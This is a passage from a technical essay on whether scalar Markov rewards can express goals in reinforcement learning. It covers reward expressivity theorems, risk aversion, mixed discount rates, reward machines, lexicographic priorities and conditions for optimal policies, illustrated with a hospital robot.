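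The same reasoning applies to tasks with many more than two states. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result, shows that we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever making the policy worse. If a reward expresses the task, any policy at least as good as an acceptable one must also be acceptable. We must therefore be able to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The two XOR policies fail this condition because they differ in both states and the policies in between are unacceptable.

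The task "always move in the same direction" has the same problem. In a grid where the state is the agent's position, four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. Any two of them differ in every square, so changing one into another a square at a time produces policies that turn somewhere. No Markov reward can rank all four above every policy that turns.

Step-by-step rewards can't express some further tasks if all acceptable policies must have equal returns. Suppose the hospital accepts every policy except GG, the garden both ways. If CC, CG and GC have equal returns, GG must have the same return, because G(CC) + G(GG) = G(CG) + G(GC). But if the acceptable policies only need higher returns than GG, the hospital's original reward works, because it gives them returns of 9, 7 and 5 and gives GG a return of 3.

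Abel and colleagues also give an example in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one just in a state the agent never reaches. This is weaker evidence against Markov rewards, since the two policies behave identically and a history-based reward can't separate them either. The difficulty also disappears if the designer judges policies by their value from every state, but that change doesn't help with the XOR task.

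Abel and colleagues combine these results in Theorem 4.1, which states that for each of the three kinds of task, there is at least one environment and one task that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho, in an informal summary, extend this to every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state, a deterministic policy is a choice of action, so the designer can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others.

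### Deciding whether a reward exists

We don't have to search for a counterexample each time. Abel and colleagues give a method that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task and environment, or proves that none exists. It relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. Then

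J = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The environment and the policy determine the weights ρ, so the only unknowns are the rewards R(s, a). Each requirement of the task becomes a linear equation or inequality. Policies that should tie must have equal sums, and a policy that should beat another must have a sum larger by at least some margin ε. A linear program then finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. The rewards need some limit on their size, since doubling them all would double ε. If the largest possible ε is above zero, these rewards express the task, and if it isn't, no rewards can.

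Here is the hospital's alternating task with γ = ½. Let x_C and x_G be the rewards for taking the corridor and the garden on the way out, and y_C and y_G the rewards on the way back. Two of the requirements are

CG beats CC: x_C + ½ y_G ≥ x_C + ½ y_C + ε

GC beats GG: x_G + ½ y_C ≥ x_G + ½ y_G + ε

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the rewards leaves 0 ≥ 2ε. The margin can't be positive, so the task has no Markov reward.

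The program only has to compare acceptable policies with unacceptable ones that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state. These comparisons are enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any worse policy into an optimal one, and the last policy before the series reaches the acceptable set is one that the program has already compared.

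The running time is polynomial, so it grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. But that size includes the designer's list of ranked policies or trajectories, and a complete ranking of policies can be enormous. The polynomial running time also requires that rewards can take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

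The designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same states and actions. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B, which makes the agent settle in A in the first environment and in B in the second. A reward that depends only on the state can express the task in either environment alone, but no single reward of this kind works in both. In this example, a reward that also depends on the action would work in both.

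### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues used the linear program to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are in small environments. For each data point, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked, for each set, whether a Markov reward could express it. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, randomly chosen transition probabilities and a discount of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

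In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward that could express them. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others than when they also had to tie with one another. The expressible share fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew larger and as the policies within a set became more different. We would expect the last result if acceptable policies have to be connected by single-state changes. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

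The experiment shows that step-by-step rewards can fail to capture goals outside specially constructed examples. It doesn't measure how often they fail for goals people actually have, because its goals were random sets of policies. People's goals may be more regular than random sets, and designers may already choose their states with the goal in mind.

A second experiment tested learning on a task that does have a Markov reward. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Two policies were acceptable, both very cautious. Under either one, an agent next to the fire made the safe move, at right angles to the direct route, and relied on a slip to make progress. An agent trained on the reward from the linear program quickly learned one of these policies. The usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour.

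### Attitudes to risk

Some goals depend only on a trajectory's total reward, or return. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The expected returns are 5 and 5.5, so an agent that maximizes expected return takes the gamble, though many people would choose the sure 5. If we score each run by the square root of its return, as the hospital did with doses, the order reverses, because the sure option scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble averages ½√11 ≈ 1.66.

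The square root of total earnings is a valid trajectory score, so a history-based reward can express this attitude to risk. A Markov reward has trouble because the value of a gain depends on what the agent has already earned. Suppose the agent faces the same choice at the end of a run in which it has earned 100. The sure 5 gives a score of √105 ≈ 10.247, while the gamble averages ½(√100 + √111) ≈ 10.268. The agent should therefore refuse the gamble when it has nothing and accept it when it has 100. If its state is the same in both cases, a Markov reward gives it no reason to choose differently.

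One might still hope to find a second Markov reward whose returns are the square roots of the first one's. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible when γ is at least ½. If two Markov rewards put all infinite trajectories in the same order, then their returns must satisfy

G₁ = b G₂ + a, with b > 0.

So the only possible changes are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant, and neither affects the agent's attitude to risk. The theorem therefore rules out the standard formulas for risk aversion, which use powers, logarithms, exponentials or quadratics.

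For example, let γ = ½, and suppose the first reward gives 1 for the best action, 0 for the worst and 0.75 for a middling one. Taking the middling action forever gives a return of 0.75 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 1.5. Taking the best action twice and the worst one forever after also gives 1 + ½ = 1.5. The second reward must also give these two trajectories equal returns, so it has to place the middling action three quarters of the way from worst to best, and not √0.75 ≈ 0.87 of the way. When γ is at least ½, every middling action has some sequence of best and worst actions with the same return as repeating it forever, so the same argument fixes every action's reward relative to the best and worst. Discounting plays a similar role here to the one probability played when break-even gambles fixed the scores of the drinks.

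Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem needs γ to be at least ½, but in practice γ is usually 0.9 or more. A more important assumption is that the two rewards agree on every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including ones that can't occur in the environment. If the environment is shaped like a tree, so that there is only one way to reach each state, a designer can transform the returns in any way. They argue that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would produce different behaviour in other environments. Tree-shaped environments are also a special case because you can work out from each state everything that led to it.

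### Objectives with different discount rates

A combination of Markov rewards can itself require memory. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values:

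| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the person repeats the calculation tomorrow, the best plan will again be to play for one day and then work. They end up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

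Seen from the first day, play t days later is weighted by 0.5^t and work by 0.9^t, so the weight of play relative to work is (5/9)^t, or about 0.56 after one day and 0.05 after five. A day of play is worth 0.5 today against 0.3 for work, but tomorrow it is worth 0.25 against 0.27. The best plan is therefore to play once and then work, which requires knowing how much time has passed. With a single state and a Markov reward, the best action is the same every day, so no such reward makes this the only optimal plan.

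Pitis turns the example into an impossibility theorem. If the objectives may have different discounts, no combined preference that ignores history can satisfy all of the theorem's conditions. Each objective and the combined preference must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. Two plans that are equally good under every objective must also be equally good under the combined preference. The method of combining must work for any objectives and give each of them some influence.

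The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which the combined value must be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, with fixed weights. If two plans are equally good for the second objective but differ by D for the first, their combined values differ by w₁D. When the same action is added before both plans, this difference becomes w₁γ₁D under the first objective's discount, but it must also equal γw₁D under the combined preference's own discount γ. So γ = γ₁. Two plans that differ only for the second objective give γ = γ₂. The two objectives' discounts must then be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

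In an earlier workshop paper, Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022) considered the sum of several rewards with different discounts. According to Skalse and Abate, they showed that the best policy for the sum may have to change over time, even though each reward is Markov. This matters for any system that serves several people, since they may not all be equally patient.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights change. After each action, each objective's weight is multiplied by its own discount and divided by the combined discount. With a combined discount of 0.9 and starting weights of 1 for both play and work, the weight of play falls to 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 after a day, while the weight of work stays at 1. Another day of play is then worth 0.56 × 0.5 ≈ 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 from work, so the person keeps to the plan. This method needs only one extra number for each objective.

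But it gives the first day's preferences control over every later day. Pitis considers this a strong argument against insisting on dynamic consistency over long periods, because preferences change and nobody should be bound by those of their ancestors. As a compromise, Pitis proposes letting the influence of past preferences fade gradually. The theorem would also lose its force if there were one correct discount rate for everybody, which Pitis leaves open.

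### Adding memory to the state

Defenders of scalar reward have the same reply to all these examples: add the missing information to the state, as the hospital's log did with the outward route. For the goal of repeating the first action, the state has to include which action came first:

| Remembered | Action | Reward | Remembered next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a | 0 | a |
| Nothing | b | 0 | b |
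| a | a | 1 | – |
| a | b | 0 | – |
| b | a | 0 | – |
| b | b | 1 | – |

Without discounting, aa and bb now have a return of 1, and ab and ba have a return of 0. The equation from the start of the section no longer holds, because the reward for a on the second step depends on what the agent remembers. Yet the reward is Markov again, since it depends only on the latest action and the enlarged state.

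The same change works for any history-based reward if the state contains the whole history. Goals of this kind violate only the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, temporal γ-indifference. So the examples in this section show that a Markov reward on the original states can't express every goal, but they don't rule out that a scalar reward can.

Abel and colleagues anticipate the reply. In their setting, the designer is given an environment with fixed states, and they think it natural to ask what a Markov reward can express there. If the reward may depend on history, the designer also has to decide how the state should change. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether choosing the states is part of specifying the goal. In practice it often is, and it is more useful to ask how much memory a goal needs.

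### Reward machines

Many goals need only a little memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to specify such goals. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states. Events in the environment move it between these states, and its current state determines which reward function applies.

In one of their examples, an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it receives 1 point and the task ends. If it steps on a decoration at any time, the task ends with no points. Reaching the office therefore earns a point only if the agent already has the coffee, which can't be determined from its position alone. Repeating the first action needs a machine with three states: "nothing yet",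 "a first" and "b first".

The rewards are Markov once we combine the environment's state with the machine's. We can then use any standard learning algorithm, but it has more states to learn about. If the environment has 1,000 states and the machine has three, there are 3,000 combinations.

Toro Icarte and colleagues partly offset this drawback by giving the agent access to the machine. If the agent enters the office without coffee, it can use the designer's rules to work out what would have happened if it had been carrying coffee, and learn from that case too. Each action therefore produces one training example for every state of the machine. The simplest version of the method, which stores values in a table, still converges to the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

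Splitting the task into separate stages can be less reliable. Another experiment in the same paper trained one policy to fetch the coffee and another to deliver it. The first policy learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even when one further away would make the whole trip shorter. The designer has expressed the right goal, but the learning method optimizes each stage separately and misses the best route.

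A reward machine also has a fixed amount of memory. It can distinguish histories that match different patterns from a finite list, written as regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences. This is enough to handle loops, conditions and tasks in a required order, but not counting without an upper limit. A machine with eleven states can count a robot's deliveries from zero to ten, but no machine can base its reward on the exact number of deliveries in a run of unlimited length.

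### Keeping a running total

A single number can store an unlimited count. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* adds a running total of past rewards, called the stock, to the state. If c is the current stock and r is the next reward, the new stock is

c′ = (c + r) / γ.

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. Suppose γ = ½, the stock starts at 0 and the agent earns 4 and then 2. Its return is 4 + ½ × 2 = 5. After the first step, the stock is 8, and adding the next reward of 2 gives 10, twice the return. At any point, the stock plus the future return equals the original total multiplied by a known factor, so the agent can control its final total by looking only at its current state.

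The designer can then optimise a property of the final total other than its average. To make an agent collect exactly three apples, the designer gives it a reward of 1 for each apple and a starting stock of −3, and asks it to finish as close to zero as possible. With a starting stock of −2, the same agent will collect two. Without the stock, the designer would need a different history-based reward for each number of apples, and might have to train a separate agent for each. The researchers also trained one agent to finish the video game Pong with various specified scores.

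The goal of repeating the first action also fits this scheme. If action a earns a reward of 1 and action b earns 0, the two good runs total 2 and 0 and the two bad runs both total 1, so the agent should finish as far from 1 as possible. The risk-averse agent is just as easy to describe, because it maximises the average square root of its total.

Finding the best policy is harder for some of these goals than for others. When runs have a limited length and no discounting, the method can optimise the average of any function of the total. With discounting, multiplying all totals by the discount factor γ must not change which distribution is better. The square root meets this condition because √(γx) equals √γ times √x. A goal of exceeding a threshold by a fixed margin does not, because the margin doesn't shrink with the totals. For discounted runs that never end, the guarantee also requires that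 a small change in the total can't change the score disproportionately. The distance from a target meets this requirement, but the square root is too steep near zero.

### What memory costs

Storing the entire history is rarely practical. With four states and three actions, there are 12 state-action pairs at each step and up to 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, sequences over ten steps. An agent that treats every history as a separate state will almost never see the same history twice, so it can't learn from repetition. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for focusing on Markov rewards, and they doubt whether general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

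Reward machines and running totals avoid this growth by keeping only what the goal requires, so someone has to know what that is. The designer of the coffee task knew that having coffee mattered and that the order of earlier turns didn't. When engineers learn a reward from people's comparisons, they may not know which parts of the history influenced the answers. The reward can't express the goal if it uses too little memory, and any unnecessary memory increases the amount of data the agent needs.

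The agent also needs access to the memory. Suppose a visitor presses one of two buttons at random and the reward correctly gives the agent a point for pressing the same one, but the agent has no record of the visitor's choice. Either button then earns the point half the time, and training can't improve on that.

Some instructions require information that no record of a run contains. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, so one of two identical runs may comply while the other doesn't, depending on whether there was a way back. In a known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. That penalty is an ordinary Markov reward, but it becomes wrong if someone locks a door and removes the way back from other states. Skalse and Abate prove that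 if an instruction really depends on what is possible, no single reward function can express it in every environment. They suggest having the agent learn separately how easily it could get back from each state and using that estimate in its reward.

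## The case that no score for a trajectory captures strict priorities and hard limits

Suppose the hospital wants its robot to be safe first and fast second, so that speed matters only between options that are equally safe. This is a strict priority. It is also known as a lexicographic preference, because dictionaries compare the second letters of two words only when the first letters match. Write each run as a pair (safety, speed) and take three runs:

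x = (1, 0), y = (1, 1), z = (0, 5)

The hospital prefers y to x because y is as safe as x and faster. It prefers both to z, which is the fastest but unsafe. It compares policies by average safety and uses average speed only to break ties.

Now take a policy that produces y with probability 1 − e and z with probability e. Its average safety is 1 − e, while a policy that always produces x has an average safety of 1. The hospital therefore prefers x, however small e is. If a trajectory score u expressed this goal, it would have to satisfy

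(1 − e) u(y) + e u(z) < u(x) for every e above 0.

As e shrinks towards 0, the left side approaches u(y) and stays below u(x), so u(y) ≤ u(x). But the hospital prefers y to x, which requires u(y) > u(x). So no such score exists.

Adding memory to the robot's state doesn't solve this problem. Memory helped with goals such as returning by the other route because the state left out information that the reward had to depend on. Here u can already depend on everything that happens in the run, so memory adds no information. The goal violates the continuity axiom because x ranks between y and z, but no lottery over y and z is exactly as good as x.

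### A large weight on safety

A designer would probably try to approximate the goal by multiplying safety by a large weight w and adding speed. The scores are then w for x, w + 1 for y and 5 for z, so any w above 5 puts the three runs in the right order. The lottery scores

(1 − e)(w + 1) + 5e = w + 1 − e(w − 4),

which is more than w, the score of x, whenever e is below 1/(w − 4). With w = 104, the robot accepts any risk under 1% in exchange for the extra speed. With w = 1,004 it accepts any risk under 0.1%. A larger weight makes the misordered lotteries rarer but never removes them.

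The remaining error may be harmless. If every unsafe option in the building carries a risk of at least 2%, then w = 104 ranks x above all of them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that a simple scalar reward may be enough in a known and fixed environment. But a policy can take the unsafe option at random, only once in a thousand runs, and the reward will rank some such policies above x. Whether that matters depends on whether the reward has to rank every policy or only identify the best one.

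Assigning numbers directly to policies, by any method, instead of averaging scores doesn't help either. Suppose there is a slow policy and a fast policy at every level of safety between 0 and 1. At each level, the fast policy needs a higher number than the slow one, which leaves a gap between them. Gaps at different levels can't overlap because safety comes first, so both policies at the safer level outrank both at the other. Every gap contains a fraction, so each safety level has a fraction of its own. But there are more levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such numbering exists. Subramani and colleagues use rankings like this to prove that some complete and transitive orderings of policies match no numerical function.

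### Scores made of two numbers

The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if a preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, it can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. To compare two lotteries, we average each entry, weighting by probability, and go down the list until the averages differ. The lottery with the higher average there is preferred. If one entry is enough, continuity holds and the list is just von Neumann and Morgenstern's single utility. The hospital's pairs are an example with two entries.

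Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries a goal needs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives an axiom, Safety First, under which two are enough. It requires an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Preferences among safe lotteries must still satisfy all four usual axioms. Under these conditions, the disaster scores (−1, 0) and a safe outcome scores (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. The average of a lottery's first entry is then the negative of its probability of disaster.

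If preferences about the future also ignore past events, these pairs can be built up from rewards one step at a time. Let (u₁, u₂) be the score of the rest of the run. An ordinary step with reward r and discount γ before it gives

(u₁, (1 + u₁) r + γ u₂).

If the rest of the run has a 10% chance of disaster, then u₁ = −0.1, and a reward of 3 now adds only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the second entry, because a run that ends in disaster scores (−1, 0) regardless of earlier rewards. The agent has to track both its chance of staying safe and its expected reward.

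A strict priority needs a second number, but much of ordinary planning still works. In a finite environment where all the discounts are below 1, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, and it needs no memory beyond the current state.

### Other rules for several objectives

Skalse and Abate consider agents with several Markov rewards. Each reward gives a policy an expected return, and a rule turns the expected returns J₁, J₂ and so on into a ranking of policies. They examine four rules:

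- Strict priority ranks policies by J₁, breaks ties by J₂, and continues down the list.
- Max-min ranks policies by their lowest expected return.
- Threshold-counting ranks policies by how many of their expected returns reach a set level.
- The constrained rule ranks policies by J₁ until it reaches a limit. Among policies that reach the limit, it ranks by J₂.

Their main theorem is that if any Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Expected return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy earns it, so it is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Suppose a single reward R reproduces a rule that depends only on J₁ to J_k. Two policies with the same values of J₁ to J_k must then tie under R. A linear function that is equal at two points whenever k other linear functions are must be a weighted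 sum of those k, so the return under R is a weighted sum of J₁ to J_k.

Outside degenerate cases, none of the four rules is a weighted sum. With strict priority, any positive weight on J₂ lets a gain in J₂ outweigh a small enough loss in J₁, and a weight of zero leaves ties in J₁ unbroken. The degenerate cases include max-min when the same reward always has the lowest return, which reduces to that single reward, and a limit that every policy meets, which makes no difference.

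This theorem covers only Markov rewards, so it doesn't show whether a reward with memory would work. Mixing policies settles this question for three of the rules. Suppose policy A has expected returns (4, 0) and policy B has (0, 4). A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows A or B has expected returns (2, 2).

| Rule | A: (4, 0) | B: (0, 4) | Equal mixture: (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
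| Max-min | Lowest return 0 | Lowest return 0 | Lowest return 2 |
| Threshold-counting, both levels at 2 | One level reached | One level reached | Both levels reached |
| Constrained, J₁ at least 2 | Within the limit, J₂ = 0 | Outside the limit | Within the limit, J₂ = 2 |
| Strict priority | Best | Worst | In between |

Under the first three rules, the mixture beats both A and B. No trajectory score can rank a mixture above the better of its parts, so adding memory cannot make a score express these goals. Strict priority passes this test and fails only the earlier test with shrinking risks.

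The result depends on applying the rule to averages over many runs. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, points out that a designer can combine objectives at each step, over each run, or after averaging over runs. Weighted sums give the same answer at all three levels, but other rules generally don't. Suppose the two returns are doses delivered to two wards, and every run of A or B serves only one of them. If the hospital takes the minimum within each run, which is an ordinary trajectory score, A, B and the mixture all score 0. If it takes the minimum of the averages, the mixture ranks first, and no trajectory score can reproduce that ranking. The hospital therefore has to decide whether each run should serve both wards or whether serving them equally over time is enough. Weng thinks that nonlinear rules generally make sense only for the averages.

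Engineers can still train agents on many of these goals. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priority and for constraints, and suggest a general approach for any rule that changes smoothly with the expected returns. The algorithm would estimate how a small change to the policy affects each return, and so how it affects the combined value. Max-min isn't smooth, but this formula approximates it:

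(J₁e^(−αJ₁) + J₂e^(−αJ₂)) / (e^(−αJ₁) + e^(−αJ₂))

With α = 1, policies A and B each get about 0.07 and the mixture gets 2. A larger α brings the formula closer to the true minimum.

### What the agent could have done

A trajectory score also can't capture the earlier instruction to stay able to return to the start, because no record of a run shows whether there was a way back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, a term from philosophy, because they concern what is possible or necessary as well as what actually happens. They write the reward for a modal task as R(s, a, τ), where s is the state, a is the action and τ is the environment's transition probabilities. Once τ is fixed, this is an ordinary Markov reward, so modal tasks don't need to violate any of the axioms. The only difficulty is that no single ordinary reward works for every τ.

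A designer might want a modal task because it tolerates mistakes about the environment. Suppose engineers train the robot in a simulator that underestimates how slippery the stairs are. A robot that learned to avoid falling may walk along the top step, while one that learned to avoid places from which it could quickly fall will keep further away. Skalse and Abate also link modal tasks to research on side effects, which tries to stop agents from needlessly closing off options.

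Skalse and Abate's idea of learning separately how easily the robot could get back to the start also applies here. Alongside its main task, the agent learns the value of a second task that it never has to carry out. For the stairs, the second task gives a reward of 1 for falling and has a low discount factor, such as 0.7. Its value is 1 if the robot could fall on its next step, and 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, if the robot is five steps from falling. The designer subtracts this value from the main reward, so the penalty grows as the danger gets closer. Standard methods such as Q-learning allow the agent to learn the second task's value while doing something else. Skalse and Abate haven't tested the method. They expect it to converge in small environments but worry that the agent may explore too little of what matters for the second task.

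### Goals without a reward

A goal is of little use to an agent if it has no best policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) examines when a goal stated only as a preference has a best policy. Its model, the Direct Preference Process, consists of finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment, and a preference between distributions over complete trajectories. The environment may respond to the whole history, as a person does in conversation with a chatbot. The policy and any reward may also depend on the history, so no failure in this model comes from a lack of memory.

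A policy is optimal in this model if it is at least as good as every other policy from every history that can occur, not only from the start.

The key condition is a weaker form of independence that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. It requires that if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with some C is at least as good as A mixed with the same C in the same proportion. Ordinary independence also requires the converse. Under consistency, mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

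Their example of unacceptable risk shows the difference. Let E be an event that the hospital will not tolerate, such as the robot hitting a patient. If a policy never leads to E, its value is the average of an ordinary score u. If it leads to E with some probability P above 0, its value is

β e^P,

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and β is below every value of u. The constant β must also be negative, because otherwise a higher risk would give a higher value. Let u be the number of doses delivered and β = −1. Delivering three doses safely is worth 3 and delivering one is worth 1. If we mix each with a 10% chance of a collision, both are worth −e^0.1, or about −1.11. The preference for three doses has become a tie, which weak independence permits and full independence forbids. Continuity fails as well. Any chance of a collision puts the value below −1, so no lottery over three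 doses and a collision is exactly as good as one dose.

Another of their examples ranks distributions by the average of one score and breaks ties by the average of a second, as the hospital does with safety and speed. This goal satisfies full independence and fails only continuity. Under strict priority, the hospital still prefers more doses among policies with the same collision risk, whereas under unacceptable risk it stops caring about doses once there is any chance of a collision.

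### A consistent ranking with no best policy

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove in their Proposition 14 that a complete and transitive ranking can lack an optimal policy. Their example takes two steps. The agent starts by seeing a green light, and at each step it can "wait" or "press". After each action the light is green or red with equal probability, whichever action the agent chose.

Under this goal, more presses are better if a run is certain to begin with a green light, then waiting, then green again, and fewer are better otherwise. This gives every distribution a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive.

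At the start, no policy can make the second light certain to be green, so fewer presses are better and the only optimal plan is never to press. But if the agent waits and the light turns green, the opening is now certain, so more presses are better and the agent should press. No policy can both press and not press after this history, so none is optimal from every history.

The ranking violates even weak independence. Among runs that open in this way, one with a press ranks above one without. Mixing each with a run that opens differently reverses the order. The hospital similarly reversed its preference about sending the robot by the corridor both ways on at least half of its runs.

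### Why weak independence is enough

Theorem 15 of Colaço Carr and colleagues states that if the preference is complete, transitive and weakly independent over the trajectories that can occur, then some deterministic policy is optimal. It also gives a test for optimality. Write D(π, h) for the distribution over complete runs when the agent follows policy π from history h, and D(π, h·a) for the same when it first takes action a and then follows π. The policy π is optimal if

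D(π, h) ≽ D(π, h·a) for every action a and every unfinished history h that can occur.

In other words, the agent can never do better by changing a single action and then returning to π.

The proof first extends weak independence to mixtures of many parts. If we replace each part with one that is at least as good, the mixture is at least as good as before. We can show this by replacing the parts one at a time. Each replacement is an application of weak independence, with the rest of the mixture as C.

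The rest of the proof works backwards from the end. Once a run is complete, there is nothing left to decide, so all policies are equally good. Now suppose that π is at least as good as any rival from every history with t + 1 steps. Take a history h with t steps and a rival policy π′. From h, the rival produces a mixture over its possible next actions and the observations that follow them. We can improve on this mixture, or at least not make it worse, in three moves:

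1. After the next action and observation, switch from π′ to π. By assumption, π is at least as good from each of those longer histories, so the new mixture is at least as good as the old one. It consists of the distributions D(π, h·a), weighted by how often π′ takes each action.
2. Replace every action in this mixture with the best one, a*. There is a best action because the number of actions is finite and the ranking is complete and transitive. The result is D(π, h·a*).
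3. Follow π from h straight away. By the test, D(π, h) is at least as good as D(π, h·a*).

So π is at least as good as the rival from h. We repeat the argument one step earlier each time until we reach the start of the run. To find a policy that passes the test, we also work backward from the end, choosing the best action at each history given the choices already made for later histories.

None of this uses numbers or continuity. If the goal has a reward, the test becomes the Bellman equation, the standard condition for optimality in reinforcement learning.

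Here is the method at work on safety and speed. The robot can take the garden, which always gives (1, 0.4), or the corridor, which is clear half the time and crowded half the time. In the corridor it sees which and then chooses its pace:

| Corridor | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Crowded | (1, 0) | (0.9, 1) |

If safety comes first, the robot should go fast when the corridor is clear and slowly when it is crowded. The corridor then averages (1, 0.5), which beats the garden's (1, 0.4), so the robot should take the corridor.

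If a limit replaces the strict priority, average safety must be at least 0.95, and within that limit faster is better. Judged from the start, the best plan is to take the corridor and always go fast, because average safety is then exactly 0.95 and speed is 1. But when the robot finds the corridor crowded, going fast from there has a safety of only 0.9, so the plan that was best from the start now breaks the limit. No policy is therefore optimal from every history. Engineers who use such a limit usually settle for the plan that is best from the start.

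The axioms separate these goals as follows:

| Goal | Weak independence | Full independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unacceptable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Max-min of average returns | No | No | Yes |
| Limit on one average return | No | No | No |

Theorem 15 covers the top two rows. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a goal in the other rows may still have an optimal policy in a particular environment.

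The policy in the theorem may use the full history, which real agents rarely store. Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that an agent that remembers only a summary can be optimal if, at each step, all histories with the same summary share at least one optimal action. For example, the robot could forget which ward it visited first if the same action is best in both cases. They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check, which has two parts. First, the preference depends only on how often each pair of summary and action occurs, and its ranking of those frequencies is weakly independent. Second, the current summary and action determine the chances of each next observation and the next summary.

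These results show that a goal can be usable without a reward, at least for runs of limited length, but they don't provide a learning algorithm. The backward method requires knowledge of the environment and comparisons between whole distributions, whereas people in preference training usually compare two individual runs. Strict priorities are also hard to apply to estimates, because estimates from a limited number of runs seldom tie exactly, even when the true risks are equal. An agent that took its estimates literally would almost never consider speed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* mentions an algorithm that allows some slack in each objective before moving to the next.

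### Tiny risks

One objection is that hardly anyone has strict priorities. If the hospital put safety strictly first, it would leave the robot on its charger whenever a delivery added even a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting someone. Speed would almost never affect its choice of policy, since two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk. Hospitals do send robots out, so they must accept some risk in return for something else.

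Continuity requires little more than this. For the runs x, y and z, there must be some risk e at which the hospital is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that gives y with probability 1 − e and z otherwise. If that risk is one in a million, then the weight w = 4 + 1/e = 1,000,004 expresses the hospital's preferences over all lotteries on these three runs. On this view, a strict priority is just a large weight that nobody has calculated.

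Supporters of strict priorities accept part of this. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* says that such priorities suit only objectives that people can't trade off, and that these cases may be less common in practice. Its example of a possible top priority is keeping an AI system inside its test environment. Weng mentions treatments for life-threatening illness, where it may be impossible to put death and well-being on one scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* says more generally that if the reward hypothesis is true, no goal can involve values that lack a common measure. But patients accept operations with a small risk of death to get rid of pain. They may find the comparison dreadful and be unable to name a rate of exchange, yet they don't behave as if the smallest risk of death outweighed everything else.

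The objection is much weaker against limits above zero, which engineers use regularly. A hospital that tolerates a 1% risk doesn't refuse tiny risks, but no trajectory score captures its goal. Bowling and colleagues count such constraints among the goals that violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the slow route takes 10 minutes with no risk and the fast route takes 6 minutes with a 4% risk. The hospital wants the shortest average time with an average risk of at most 1%. The best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of its runs, which gives an average risk of 1% and an average time of 9 minutes.

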